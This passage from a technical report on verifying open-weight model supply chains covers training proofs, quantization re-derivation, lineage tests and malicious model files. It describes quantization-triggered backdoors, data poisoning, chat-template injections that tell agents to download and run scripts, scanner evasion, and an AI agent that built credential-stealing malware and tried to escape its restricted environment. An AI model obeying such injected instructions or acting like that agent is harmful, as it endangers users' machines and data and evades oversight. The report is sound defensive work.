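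Inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), the work runs as ordinary computation, without the extra computation a mathematical proof requires. Su and colleagues call the efficiency of TEEs "appealing", though they give no overhead figure. Anyone relying on the result must trust the manufacturer, the secrecy of the signing keys and the barrier around the protected area. Su and colleagues also cite recent work showing that AI programs in such hardware can still be attacked through the chip's internal workings and the surrounding system.

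Physical access is a particular problem because the trainer whose honesty is in doubt often owns the machine. TEE.fail, an attack published in October 2025, extracted secret keys, including some attestation keys, from up-to-date servers by tapping the connection between processor and memory. Someone with a stolen attestation key could sign a record of a training run that never happened. A chip in a cloud provider's locked building is harder to attack than one in the publisher's own data centre, but the user then has to trust the cloud provider too.

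Even a flawless chip can prove only which program it ran. Akgül and colleagues warn that TEEs alone can't settle disputes about which data a trainer used. If the program reads one dataset but records the digest of another, the record will be false even though its signature is genuine. Somebody has to read the program to rule this out, which is at least possible because training code is ordinary source code.

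### Cost, trust and scale

| Method | What it establishes | Who or what must be trusted | Reported cost | Largest demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning samples | The sampled steps match the record, within a tolerance | Whoever reruns the steps; for Liu and Sharma's fast version, the obscured program | 14% more computing (Su and colleagues, estimated); up to 19% more time (Liu and Sharma) | Training of a whole model with 2 billion weights (Liu and Sharma) |
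| Zero-knowledge proof | Every proved step is correct, in whole-number arithmetic | The cryptography and the checking software | Up to 13 minutes for one update on one example (Liao and colleagues) | One LoRA update on 13 billion weights (Liao and colleagues) |
| Trusted hardware | A particular program ran and produced this output | The chip's maker, its keys and whoever has physical access | Su and colleagues give no figure | Su and colleagues give none |

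Liu and Sharma checked the training of a whole model with 2 billion weights (first row), while Liao and colleagues proved only the updates to a small adapter for a model with 13 billion (second row). For now, rerunning seems the most practical choice for large runs. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* reaches a similar conclusion. Its preferred plan is to evaluate randomly sampled records on machines with no outside network connection, which would also help protect confidential data. Zero-knowledge proofs are its fallback if they mature.

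Any of these methods requires preparation, because a publisher who didn't save the checkpoints and the batch order can't produce them when a customer asks later. A security framework could therefore require publishers to publish a digest of each checkpoint during training and keep enough material for an approved auditor to rerun a sample. The storage cost would be modest for an organisation that can afford the training. For a model like DeepSeek's, each checkpoint takes about 16 gigabytes, so a hundred would take 1.6 terabytes, plus the extra state that the training program needs to resume.

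### Why the proofs have to join up

Suppose Meta proves that it trained Llama honestly, and DeepSeek proves that it fine-tuned a base model honestly. Both proofs could be valid even if DeepSeek had started from a tampered copy of Llama. The user also has to check that the base model in DeepSeek's proof is the trained model in Meta's proof.

In *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, Balan, Learney and Wood (2025) apply cryptographic verification to six stages: collecting raw data, preparing it, training a model, evaluating it, using it, and removing particular data from the finished model. Each stage needs its own proof, as well as proof that its input is the previous stage's output. Balan and colleagues knew of no complete chain of these proofs when they wrote the paper.

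They identify data preparation as a weak point. A camera can sign a photograph, but cropping or resizing the photograph invalidates the signature, and preparing images for training often involves such changes. A publisher could sign the cleaned dataset, but users would then have to trust the cleaning software unless the publisher also proved the cleaning step.

Comparing digests doesn't always work either. An OMS signature covers the model's files as users download them, while Liang and colleagues prove statements about a whole-number copy of the weights and use a different form of commitment. Even if both describe the same model, they could share no value that a user could compare. The publisher would also need to prove that one set of weights is a correct conversion of the other. Balan and colleagues therefore ask for proof methods that link efficiently, as well as faster proofs of individual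 stages.

### When honest training uses poisoned data

*Trusting What You Cannot See* lists the absence of data poisoning among the things its client verifies. The client can detect poison that a provider adds to an agreed dataset, because the data would no longer match the commitment, but it can't detect poison that was already in the dataset when the parties agreed on it.

Suppose an attacker plants documents in a clean dataset D, turning it into D′. The publisher commits to D′, honestly runs the stated code on it and gets a backdoored model M′. The statement "this code turned D′ into M′" is true. Any proof system must be complete, meaning that an honest prover can always convince the verifier of a true statement. A better proof system therefore makes it more certain that the verifier will accept M′.

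DeepSeek could have been in this position when it trained R1 on public code repositories where "Pliny the Liberator" had planted text. A valid proof of every training step would not have stopped the planted text from working. The same problem applies to the training code, because proving that the publisher ran the stated program doesn't show that the program was good.

The commitment to the data would become useful once someone discovered the poison. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, which lets a publisher prove that a committed dataset produced a committed model and lets auditors ask questions later. An auditor with a list of the planted documents could ask whether any were in the dataset, without seeing the rest. But the auditor has to know what to look for. Until someone does, a user who wants to find a backdoor has to examine the model itself.

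## Tracing a model through fine-tuning and quantization

Even a complete set of training proofs would only cover the model up to DeepSeek's weights, but the company in the running example runs bartowski's 4-bit copy. The company can't use DeepSeek's signed digests to check that copy, because neither a faithful conversion nor a backdoored one would match them. The same is true of any fine-tuned version.

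If bartowski kept good enough records, the company could check the copy by repeating the conversion (re-derivation). Without records, statistical tests can still show that two models probably share an ancestor, but they reveal much less about what was done to them afterwards.

### How many popular files anyone could rebuild

Liu and Tsai measured how often re-derivation is possible. In August 2026 they took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, dropped two that had no weight file, and picked one file from each of the other 198. An outsider who wanted to rebuild such a file would need four things from the converter:

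- the full-precision weights
- the version of the quantization program
- the importance matrix, if the converter used one
- the build environment, meaning the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings behind that program

No repository supplied all four, so what Liu and Tsai call the independent verifiability rate was 0 out of 198.

The zero is partly due to the GGUF format, which has no field for the build environment, so no file could have passed on its metadata alone. Liu and Tsai also searched the model cards. On 19 cards, the converter named the llama.cpp release, and 18 of those cards used standard templates from two publishers. The weights and importance matrix were much easier to find. Both were available for 111 repositories if only full-precision files supplied by the converter counted, and for 148 if weights in the declared base model's repository also counted.

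A file can sometimes be reproduced even when its record is missing, so Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files from four of bartowski's repositories. The files were a 4-bit and an 8-bit copy of each of four Qwen models. bartowski discloses more than most converters, including the full-precision file, the importance matrix and the llama.cpp release. But Liu and Tsai could reproduce only one file, an 8-bit one, from the information on the model cards. When they added two settings that the cards omitted, they reproduced seven of the eight on x86, the processor family that Intel and AMD make, and five on arm64, the family in Apple's computers.

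One omitted setting was the recipe for each tensor. A "4-bit" file is a mixture, because converters store the more sensitive tensors with more bits. bartowski had departed from the program's standard mixture for three of the four models. Anyone can read the actual choices in the header of the finished file, but they can't be reproduced from the format name on the card. For the smallest Qwen model, bartowski had published 23 differently compressed copies. Liu and Tsai matched none of them using the format names and all 23 using the recipes. Using the recipe also worked for a 4-bit copy of a model from IBM.

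The file that never matched was made with an older release of llama.cpp, which was adapted to the processor of the machine that compiled it. Liu and Tsai tried six configurations without finding the one bartowski used, and their best attempt reproduced about half the tensors. Some older files may never be reproducible unless the person who converted them remembers which machine they used.

### Why a compiler setting changes the bytes

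The other omitted setting was floating-point contraction. Programs often calculate a × b + c. A processor can round after both the multiplication and the addition, or it can do both operations in one step and round once. The compiler decides which, and the answers can differ. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02. In two steps, 1.0201 rounds to 1.02 and the answer is 0, whereas a single step gives 0.0001.

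These small differences matter mainly because the converter searches for the best scale for each block of weights. When two scales are almost equally good, a rounding difference can change which one the converter picks, and a different scale can produce different codes. In the earlier example, a weight of 0.0683 with a scale of 0.01 became code 7. With a scale of 0.0106, it would become code 6.

Liu and Tsai quantized the same weights on an Apple machine and an x86 machine, using the program's default settings. The results differed between the machines in three of the four formats. Turning contraction off made all four match, with no measurable effect on how well the model predicted text. A proposal to turn it off by default in llama.cpp was still waiting for approval in September 2026, although it looks like an easy decision.

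The importance matrix is harder to standardise. Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same sample text with the stated release of llama.cpp, and none of its 186 entries matched the original exactly. The typical difference was about 0.005%, but using the recomputed matrix changed 141 of the 335 tensors in the finished file. Whoever converts a model therefore has to publish the matrix, because the sample text isn't enough to reproduce the file exactly.

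Accepting small differences, as verifiers do when they rerun training, might be simpler and could still expose crude tampering, which moves each altered weight about 20 times as far as honest differences do. However, a verifier who doesn't know the build environment has to allow for several possible ones. Liu and Tsai calculate that an attacker could then alter nearly 0.2% of the weights without standing out, or about two million in a model with 1.5 billion.

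A careful attacker needs far fewer. Liu and Tsai slightly changed the numbers for a single word, which made a model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their statistical checks detected the change. The limits on rounding error in Sharif's IETF draft probably wouldn't detect it either, but an exact comparison would.

### What a converter's signature leaves unproved

An OMS signature from bartowski would not tie the 4-bit copy to DeepSeek's weights. Even if bartowski signed a statement naming DeepSeek's digest as the input, that would only be bartowski's claim.

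Liu and Tsai propose a way to make the claim checkable. The converter would sign a manifest that specifies the source weights, recipe, importance matrix, build environment, tokenizer and chat template. Other people would repeat the conversion and publish signed results in a public append-only log, whether or not their output matched. Most users would only look up the result. If the settings allow just one correct output, one person who honestly repeats the conversion is enough to expose a false copy.

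Rebuilding only a random sample of the file would seem to save work. The odds work much as they do for sampled training steps. If someone has altered m of the file's N units and a verifier checks k at random, the chance of hitting at least one altered unit is roughly

1 − e^(−km/N),

so a 95% chance requires k = (N/m) × ln 20, or about 3N/m. With 1,000 altered units in a million, that comes to 2,996 checks.

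The number of checks needed rises quickly as the attacker alters less. The verifier needs about 30,000 checks if 100 units were altered, and 950,000, nearly the whole file, if only one was. The attack on "the opposite of hot" changed one row of one tensor, so sampling would very likely have missed it. The verifier also has to confirm that the source weights are the signed ones. An ordinary digest covers the whole file, so the verifier has to download all of it, about 14 gigabytes for a model with seven billion weights. After downloading it, the verifier may as well repeat the full conversion.

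### Full-precision weights that misbehave only when quantized

Re-derivation gives no protection against the attack in *Mind the Gap*, in which an honest conversion turns harmless-looking weights into a malicious copy. The attack works on the GGUF formats that most people use, and the attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Fine-tune a model until it misbehaves, then quantize it and note the rounded value of each weight.
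2. Train the full-precision model to behave well again, but let each weight move only between its current value and the rounded one.
3. Publish the full-precision model and wait for volunteers to convert it.

In the earlier example, quantization rounds the weight 0.0683 to 0.07. The attacker can change the weight to any value between those two numbers, and it will probably still round to 0.07. Billions of these small changes are enough to hide the bad behaviour at full precision, and rounding then reverses most of them. Each block's scale depends on its weights, so the attacker doesn't change the roughly one-fifth of weights that affect the scale most.

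The table gives the results of three separate attacks on Llama 3.1, in the version with eight billion weights.

| Behaviour | Original model | Attacked model at full precision | Its 4-bit copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes code with no detected security flaw | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
| Refuses harmless requests | 0.7% | 1.4% | 24.2% |
| Mentions McDonald's in its answer | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% |

A company that compared models by their security scores would have preferred the attacked one, and scores on general knowledge hardly changed. The attacker could also target nine GGUF formats with a single model, usually with somewhat weaker effects, and so wouldn't need to guess which format a user will download. In another experiment, on a three-billion-parameter Qwen model, harmful requests succeeded 8% of the time at full precision and 93.7% of the time in the 4-bit copy.

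The attack may take some skill to reproduce. Liu and Tsai ran the published code on a smaller model and didn't get a working backdoor, though they describe this as a preliminary attempt.

One defence is to add random noise to the weights before quantizing, which pushes many of them out of the ranges the attacker relied on. For Llama 3.1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001 restored code security to its original level, but 0.001 began to damage the model. The Qwen model needed 0.001. Nobody has a rule for choosing the level in advance, and anyone who added noise when converting a model would have to publish the random seed so that others could re-derive the quantized copy.

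A converter can also choose an importance matrix that damages the model in a way that suits them. Re-deriving the file with the same matrix would reproduce the damage exactly. Test results for the original model may not apply to the quantized file, so users have to test the file they intend to run. The section "Checking the weights for backdoors" covers whether testing can find a backdoor.

### When the publisher doesn't name the base model

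Sometimes a publisher presents a model as its own, so there is no conversion record to check. On 17 March 2026, the Japanese company Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0 as the largest high-performance AI model in Japan, with support from a government programme. Huxiu's *中国开源大模型成全球AI底座，多国‘套壳’现象凸显* (2026) reports that developers opened the model's configuration file within hours and found DeepSeek's name in the model-type field.

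In September 2026, the Saudi company HUMAIN announced a "100% Saudi Model" called HUMAIN M3. Readers noticed that it had 428 billion weights, with 23 billion active at a time, the same numbers as MiniMax M3 from China. The person who announced it then confirmed that it was based on MiniMax's model.

Both companies had left the clue visible, but anyone who wanted to hide a model's origin could edit a configuration file in seconds. A matching size suggests that two models share a design, but their weights could still be unrelated.

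Hugging Face has a base-model tag for this purpose, but the uploader fills it in. A publisher who wants to hide a base model can leave the tag blank or name another model. Even a tag filled in honestly can be too vague for re-derivation. Liu and Tsai treat their figure of 148 repositories as an upper limit partly because the tag on a fine-tuned model may lead to its parent, even though the converter used the fine-tuned weights. The tag also names a repository, whose contents can change, whereas a digest would identify the exact files. There seem to be no published figures on how often these tags are wrong.

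### Testing for a common ancestor

A model's weights contain better evidence of its origin than its paperwork does. Training starts from random numbers, and some of their pattern survives in the finished model and its descendants. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses this pattern to look for evidence against the null hypothesis that two models started from independent random numbers. Two models count as independent if their starting numbers were, even if they were trained on identical data or one learned only by imitating the other's answers.

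The tester needs to know how similar two unrelated models would look. Training many unrelated models for comparison would take far too much compute, but the tester can use shuffled copies of one model instead, which take little compute to make. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, and anyone can reorder them, along with their connections, without changing the model's output. Before training, every order is equally likely, and the usual training methods treat all units alike, so training was just as likely to produce a shuffled copy of model A as A itself.

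If model B has nothing to do with A, it should resemble A no more than it resembles the shuffled copies. If B descends from A, then the fifth unit in B will still look like the fifth unit in A, and shuffling destroys that resemblance. Ignoring ties,

p = (1 + number of shuffled copies that resemble B more than A does) / (1 + number of copies).

This p-value is the chance of seeing a resemblance at least this strong if the models were independent. If A resembles B more than all 99 shuffled copies do, p is 1/100. A faster version pairs each unit in A with its closest match in B and checks whether the pairs are in the original order. Combining the results from all the layers can give p-values too small for a computer's usual number format.

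Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 public models with the same design as the seven-billion-weight version of the first Llama. The test identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs. One of the related models had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Meta's Llama 2. To check for false alarms, they trained two models on the same data from different random numbers, and the test correctly found no relation.

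Comparing the models' answers would have been less reliable. CodeLlama descends from Llama 2, but its text predictions resemble Llama 2's less than those of some unrelated models do.

The random starting numbers can leave other traces in a model's published weights. In November 2026, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* reported recovering these traces and searching for the type of chip that would reproduce them. Six recent models from four Chinese companies matched NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, whose export to China the United States restricts. The match identifies the type of chip that created the initial weights, but only suggests that the same type was used for training.

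### Hiding the ancestry

A dishonest publisher can defeat the simple test by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning. The model works exactly as before, but its fifth unit, for example, no longer corresponds to the fifth unit of the original model.

Zhu and colleagues designed a second test for this case. Each unit in the relevant layers has two sets of incoming weights, and a shuffle has to move both together or the model breaks. The test matches the units of the two models twice, once for each set, and checks whether the two matchings agree. Unlike the first test, it doesn't give an exact p-value, although its results on 141 unrelated pairs behaved like one. It still found the relation after Zhu and colleagues replaced any one of 32 layers with a wider one trained from scratch. It could also identify which layers Meta kept when it made a smaller version of a Llama model.

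Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, use a measurement that shuffling can't change. In each block of the model, one matrix, W_in, feeds the hidden units and another, W_out, carries their results onward. A shuffle P changes W_in to P·W_in and W_out to W_out·Pᵀ. Since PᵀP is the identity matrix I,

W_out·Pᵀ·P·W_in = W_out·W_in.

The product M = W_out·W_in is therefore the same before and after. Training pushes this product toward a multiple of I in every model, related or not, so Thakur and Khoury subtract that part. With d as the number of rows and tr M as the sum of the diagonal entries, they keep

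E = M − (tr M / d)·I.

The lineage score is the average similarity between the two models' E matrices, after matching up the blocks. It is 1 for identical models and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

Two close relatives of Llama 2 scored 0.995 and 0.996 against it, while CodeLlama, after much more training, scored 0.336. Seven unrelated models of the same size and shape scored no higher than 0.0004. In tests on language models with 30 million weights, the score separated all 21 related pairs from all 24 unrelated ones. The lowest score for a related pair was 0.855, for a model in which Thakur and Khoury had set 70% of the weights to zero.

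These results are good but rest on few independent models. The method classifies two models as related if their score beats the scores of all the unrelated models available for comparison. With seven such models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/8, or 12.5%, which would not normally count as strong evidence, however wide the gap between the scores. The test on small models used only three independent starting points. The method also works only for models with the same number of layers and the same width.

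A patient publisher might still hide the relation. Thakur and Khoury trained a small network to lower its score while keeping its behaviour, and the score fell to the level of an unrelated network with only 1.5% more error. Pushing it reliably below that level added 12% more error. They didn't try this on a language model, so the increase in error there is unknown.

In the running example, a test on the weights should connect DeepSeek's model to Llama but not to R1, despite the word "Distill" in its name. The weights came from Llama, and R1 only supplied answers for training. In Thakur and Khoury's tests, models trained from scratch by distillation scored 0.002 against their teachers. The score is symmetric, so it can't show which of two related models came first.

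A lineage test can't replace re-derivation. A copy with a backdoor in a few thousand weights is still a descendant of DeepSeek's model and would score almost as high as a copy without the backdoor.

### Tracing a model from its answers

If a publisher offers a model only as an online service, outsiders can't inspect its weights. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that compares outputs instead. It sends the same random prompts to the suspect model and its possible parents, then counts how often the suspect and each possible parent give the same next token. It also queries control models, which are meant to be unrelated to the suspect. The null hypothesis is that a possible parent agrees with the suspect no more often than a control does. To conclude that the suspect derives from that parent, the test must reject this hypothesis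 for every control, with stricter thresholds to allow for the number of comparisons.

On more than 600 models from Hugging Face, with 3,000 prompts each, the test found 80 to 90% of the true parent-descendant relations, and 90 to 95% of the parents it named were correct. The largest models had four billion weights, half the size of the model in the running example.

Using more prompts helped the test find more true relations but didn't fix the false accusations, because the test also detected weak similarities between models that merely had similar training. Two medical models built separately, for example, may often agree because they learned from similar texts. The choice of controls matters even more. With only four controls picked at random, the share of accusations that were correct fell to 55% on one set of models and below 10% on a more varied set.

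Nikolić and colleagues assume that the publisher isn't trying to fool the test. A publisher who knew about the test could alter the model's answers to reduce the overlap.

Merged models are also hard to trace because they have several parents, and many tests are designed to find only one. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) finds a model that is unusually similar to the suspect model, sets it aside, and repeats the test until no such model remains. The resulting list is meant to include every true relative, at a confidence level chosen in advance.

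### What converters and hubs would have to do

A converter who wanted others to be able to check a quantized copy would need to publish the following with it:

- the digest of the source weights
- the full-precision file and the importance matrix actually used
- the number format of each tensor
- the llama.cpp release, compiler settings and processor type
- a signature over all of this, the chat template and the finished file

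Few volunteers will record this by hand, so the software should do it. Liu and Tsai recommend that llama.cpp record its own version and build settings in every file it makes. Thousands of people wouldn't have to change their habits, because the 198 popular repositories belonged to only 61 publishers, some of whom already fill in their model cards from templates.

Hubs could do more than anyone else, because they often hold both the source weights and the copy. A hub could require a digest in the base-model tag, repeat the conversion when someone uploads a quantized copy, and publish whether the two results match. Quantizing with llama.cpp runs on CPUs, so the hub wouldn't need GPUs. Until the records are complete, the hub should ask the uploader about any mismatch, since a different compiler could explain it.

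Hubs could also run lineage tests on models with no tag. They would need a collection of unrelated models of each design for comparison, and a person to review the results. With error rates like those Nikolić and colleagues reported, a hub that automatically removed every model suspected of having an undisclosed parent would remove some by mistake.

A security framework could require that someone other than the converter rebuild a quantized copy before users run it. Few popular files would meet that requirement today. But a company with room for the 16-gigabyte original can avoid relying on a converter by downloading DeepSeek's own weights and quantizing them itself. It would then need to trust only DeepSeek and llama.cpp for this step, though it should still test the 4-bit result before using it.

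## Checking a downloaded model file for hostile code

The company has to open files that someone else wrote, whether it uses bartowski's copy or makes its own. Opening a model file can run a program with the same access to passwords and documents as the employee who opened it. An attacker can exploit this without knowing any machine learning or changing the weights.

### How opening a model can run code

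Python has a built-in format for saving objects, called pickle, and PyTorch adopted it for models. A pickle file contains instructions that Python follows to rebuild the saved object. As Kellas, Li and colleagues explain in *PICKLEBALL* (2025), some of these instructions fetch a Python function by name and others call it. In a harmless file, that function might arrange a list of numbers into a tensor. An attacker can write a file that calls a function to run operating-system commands instead. Those commands run while the model is loading, before anyone has used it.

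Security researchers have warned about pickle files since 2011, but Kellas and colleagues found them in 44.9% of the Hugging Face repositories that had at least 1,000 downloads a month in March 2025. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 29 came only in that format. Publishers who move to a safer format often leave the old pickle file beside the new one. Fine-tuners also add their own pickle files, such as ones that store training settings, to models originally published in a safer format.

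A repository can also include Python files, which publishers add when Transformers, Hugging Face's standard loading library, doesn't support a model's design. A configuration file points the library to this code, and the user has to permit it by turning on an option called `trust_remote_code`. Anyone who does so runs whatever the uploader wrote, even if the model's weights are in a safe format or missing.

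Other attacks depend on flaws in the loading software. PyTorch has a restricted mode that is meant to refuse dangerous instructions, but before version 2.6 a specially made file could still run code. In 2024, researchers found that llama-cpp-python, which lets Python programs use llama.cpp, ran the chat templates in GGUF files without any restrictions, so an attacker could use a template to take over the machine. Developers fixed both flaws, but the fixes protect only people who update. Some libraries also open more files than the user expects. Kellas and colleagues saw a speech library, MeloTTS, load a second pickle file after the main model had loaded and started running, so a check of the main file alone would have missed it.

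### What the safer formats leave open

Hugging Face released the safetensors format in 2022 as a replacement for pickle. A safetensors file holds the weights and their shapes, but no executable code. Düzgün points out that the loader also rejects any file whose declared tensors don't fill it exactly, so nobody can append a program to the end.

This protects only the weight file. A repository can hold a flawless safetensors file along with hostile Python code, a leftover pickle file or a poisoned chat template. Nor does the format restrict the values of the weights. EvilModel, a project from 2021, hid malware in the least significant bits of a model's weights, where it barely affects the model's answers, and a safetensors file could carry the same numbers. (The section "Checking the weights for backdoors" covers weights that make the model itself misbehave.)

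GGUF, the format of the 4-bit copy in the running example, isn't designed to run code on loading either, but it is less strict about its contents. The file starts with a header and a table of metadata. A list of tensors follows, and then the weights. If the weights begin at position D, and tensor i starts oᵢ bytes after that and takes up sᵢ bytes, the model's data ends at

D + max(oᵢ + sᵢ).

Programs such as llama.cpp and LM Studio read only the parts of the file that the header points to and ignore anything after them, without a warning. An attacker can put a whole program there, but would need some other way to run it because nothing reads that data.

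An attacker can use a model's chat template, written in a language called Jinja2, to add instructions to a prompt because the template runs before every reply. A user who types "What is a mortgage?" sees only those words, but the template can add a paragraph of instructions before or after them. Most software now runs templates in a restricted environment that blocks access to the operating system, but this doesn't stop them from adding instructions.

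According to Düzgün's summary, Fogel and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of attack on 18 models and four inference engines, the programs that run models. Their templates could stay dormant until a particular phrase appeared, and could hijack the tools an AI agent was using. Models in safetensors and pickle formats are open to the same attack because their templates come in a separate file.

### What attackers uploaded in late 2026

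Two of the five malicious GGUF models in Düzgün's November scan had a trojan stored after the weights, and their templates told users to run a command that unpacked it. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the uploader created 14 repositories on 22 November, 12 of them empty and named after models that people expected soon. The two real uploads had clean templates for the first few days, so anyone who inspected the templates then would have found nothing wrong.

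The trojan takes up 11.47 megabytes, which is under 0.3% of the size of a file like the company's. It can steal browser passwords, record keystrokes, take pictures through the webcam and mine cryptocurrency. One copy had half a megabyte of filler after it, so a scanner that read only the end of the file would find nothing suspicious. The uploader had compressed the other copy, which removed the byte patterns that antivirus programs recognise. According to ThreatRoundup, neither antivirus software nor pickle scanners raised an alert on the live files.

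The other three models came from a different account and were identical copies of a small Qwen model, advertised to people interested in security. When a message contained an ordinary phrase such as "What is", the template inserted a fake system instruction telling any agent that could run commands to download and run a script. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

There were probably far fewer victims than downloads. Loading any of the five files was harmless by itself. For the attack to work, the user had to paste a strange command into Windows or run the model as an agent with permission to execute commands. The total of 2,428 downloads on 27 November also includes repeat downloads by the same person. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) gives a later figure of 2,807.

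Hugging Face disabled all five repositories, but one of the models was also on Ollama's site. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reported that people could still download it there on 29 November, when the page showed 173 downloads. KIberblick confirmed that it was the same file, without downloading it, by comparing the digest in Ollama's manifest with the one Düzgün had published. A hub could block known malicious files this way with almost no effort, but it would catch only exact copies.

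A separate campaign, which the security company JFrog reported on 24 November, used both pickle and remote code. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), an AI agent called ARTEX, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, uploaded what looked like a fine-tuned Llama model. Python files and two pickle files in the upload contained the same program, which collected passwords and access keys from the machine that loaded them. The agent had also tried to break out of the template's restricted environment.

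Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model on its own machine. The program worked and posted the agent's OpenAI key and database password to Hugging Face. JFrog used this leak to identify the agent but did not identify the person directing it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign that anyone else's data had been stolen.

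Within five hours of its first upload, the account had published a second model that contained only code and no weights. Hugging Face gave no warning about it. The attack needed only a user who turned on `trust_remote_code`, so a pickle scanner had nothing to examine. Both models sent stolen data to a repository on Hugging Face. A company whose staff download models must allow connections to Hugging Face, so its firewall would probably have let the data through.

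Some fake models are even cruder imitations. On 31 October, Antipov (2026) reported in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* on a wave of fake models on Hugging Face that the company Pluto Security had investigated. People who tried to run a fake Qwen2 started a cryptocurrency miner instead. One of the most popular fakes contained no neural network. Its users would soon have noticed that they had no model, but only after the code had run.

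### Why lists of forbidden functions fail

Hugging Face runs several scanners on the files people upload. The usual kind reads a pickle file without running it and checks the name of each function the file would import against a list of forbidden ones. This is quick and catches careless attackers. But Python has a huge number of functions, and programmers keep publishing more. An attacker needs only one unlisted function that can run commands, or one that looks harmless but calls a forbidden function.

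Kellas and colleagues tested ModelScan, a widely used scanner of this type, on 84 malicious models, and it missed nine (11%). Five of the nine used functions that weren't on its list. Three fetched their payload only while running, so the file contained nothing to find. The last put its payload beyond the point where the scanner stopped reading. The true miss rate is probably higher than 11%, since 82 of the 84 models were in the collection because earlier scanners had caught them, and malware that no scanner has ever detected couldn't be in the sample.

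Another type of scanner loads the model on an isolated machine and monitors what the model does. ModelTracer, a scanner of this type, missed 40 of the 84. It looks for a few actions, such as starting a program or opening a network connection, and doesn't treat reading or writing files as suspicious. Malware can also check whether it is on a test machine and do nothing until it reaches a real one.

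In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) tested how often a determined attacker could evade detection. They used three methods to make malicious versions of 1,000 harmless models, one version per method, then scanned all 3,000 with five open-source tools. The scans raised no alarm 63% of the time for the most evasive method, and 42% and 41% of the time for the other two.

The tools behind these averages performed very differently. PickleScan and ModelScan, which rely on lists of forbidden functions, detected none of the 3,000 malicious models. Fickling, which accepts only functions on an approved list, detected them all, but it also flagged 2,834 of 3,000 benign models. ModelTracer did best in this test, with 2,681 detections and no false alarms. Its much worse result in the earlier test suggests that a scanner's score depends heavily on which malware the tester picks.

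All three methods require the victim to install an extra package or download an extra file. In the most evasive one, the package replaces a trusted part of Python with a hostile part of the same name. The model file then uses only functions whose names are on approved lists, so PyTorch's restricted mode stopped just 39 of the 1,000 models. This is a weakness in tools that check names but not the code behind them. It matters less to users than the 63% suggests, because a hostile package can usually do its damage without a model. Pradhan and colleagues recommend that tools check the Python installation for tampering, and that hubs also scan the files that list the packages users need to install.

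### Allowing only what a model needs

If a forbidden list can never be complete, a loader can instead list what a file may do and refuse everything else. PyTorch's restricted mode, the default since version 2.6, does this with a short list of PyTorch functions. But harmless models sometimes need functions outside that list. Among 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, Kellas and colleagues found 219 with at least one model that the restricted mode would refuse.

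When that happens, people tend to turn off the protection. Flair, a language-processing library, turns it off for them because none of its models would load otherwise. The user's remaining protection is Hugging Face's scanner, which marks a popular Flair model as suspicious. To establish that the model was harmless, Kellas and colleagues read both its instructions and the library's source code, which few users would do.

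Their own tool, PickleBall, works out a separate list for each library. It relies on the fact that a model saved by Flair should need only the functions required to rebuild a Flair model. The tool works in two stages:

1. It reads the library's source code, starting from the type of object the model should be. It follows every kind of object that this one can contain and notes which functions Python needs to rebuild each of them.
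2. When someone loads a model, it replaces Python's normal pickle loader and permits only those functions. If the file asks for anything else, PickleBall supplies a dummy that does nothing, and stops the program if the model tries to use it.

The dummy is there in case of mistakes in the first stage. Models often contain leftovers from training, such as optimizer settings, that aren't needed to run them. PickleBall can load such a model while keeping the leftovers inactive.

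The table shows how the four tools performed on the same 84 malicious and 252 benign models. For the two loaders, a false alarm means a benign model failed to load or work.

| Tool | Method | Malicious models missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Forbidden list | 9 (10.7%) | 16 (6.3%) |
| ModelTracer | Runs the model and watches it | 40 (47.6%) | 0 |
| PyTorch's restricted mode | One fixed approved list | 0 | 95 (37.7%) |
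| PickleBall | An approved list for each library | 0 | 51 (20.2%) |

PickleBall stopped every attack and loaded 44 more harmless models than PyTorch's restricted mode. The improvement came from four of the 16 libraries tested, including Flair, none of whose models loaded in PyTorch's restricted mode. Both tools loaded every harmless model from most of the other libraries. PickleBall loaded only 15 of the 51 models from YOLOv11, a popular image-recognition library. Making a list for a library took a median of 14 seconds, and the extra checking increased loading time by less than 2%.

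PyTorch's restricted mode refused 38% of the benign models in Kellas and colleagues' test, but only 54 of 3,000 (1.8%) in Pradhan's, which used text-generation models. Kellas and colleagues chose libraries that save unusual objects, so their result makes approved lists look more troublesome than they are for many users. A company that only runs language models could leave the restricted mode on and rarely have a benign model refused.

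PickleBall isn't yet a finished product. Kellas and colleagues had to edit the source code of five libraries by hand before the tool could analyse them. An attacker might also do harm by combining approved functions in unexpected ways, though the researchers knew of no such attack. PickleBall also relies on the installed library being genuine, so the replaced-component trick in *ShadowPickle* would probably work against it too.

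### Five real finds and 2,260 false alarms

A hub that scans everything can also get far more false alarms than real detections, because hostile files are so rare. Faisal puts the number of GGUF repositories in Düzgün's scan at 226,310, of which five were malicious. A scanner that detected every malicious model and wrongly flagged only 1% of the clean ones would report the five real cases along with about 2,260 false alarms.

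In general, if a share p of files is hostile, and the scanner flags a share d of hostile files and a share f of clean ones, the chance that a flagged file is really hostile is

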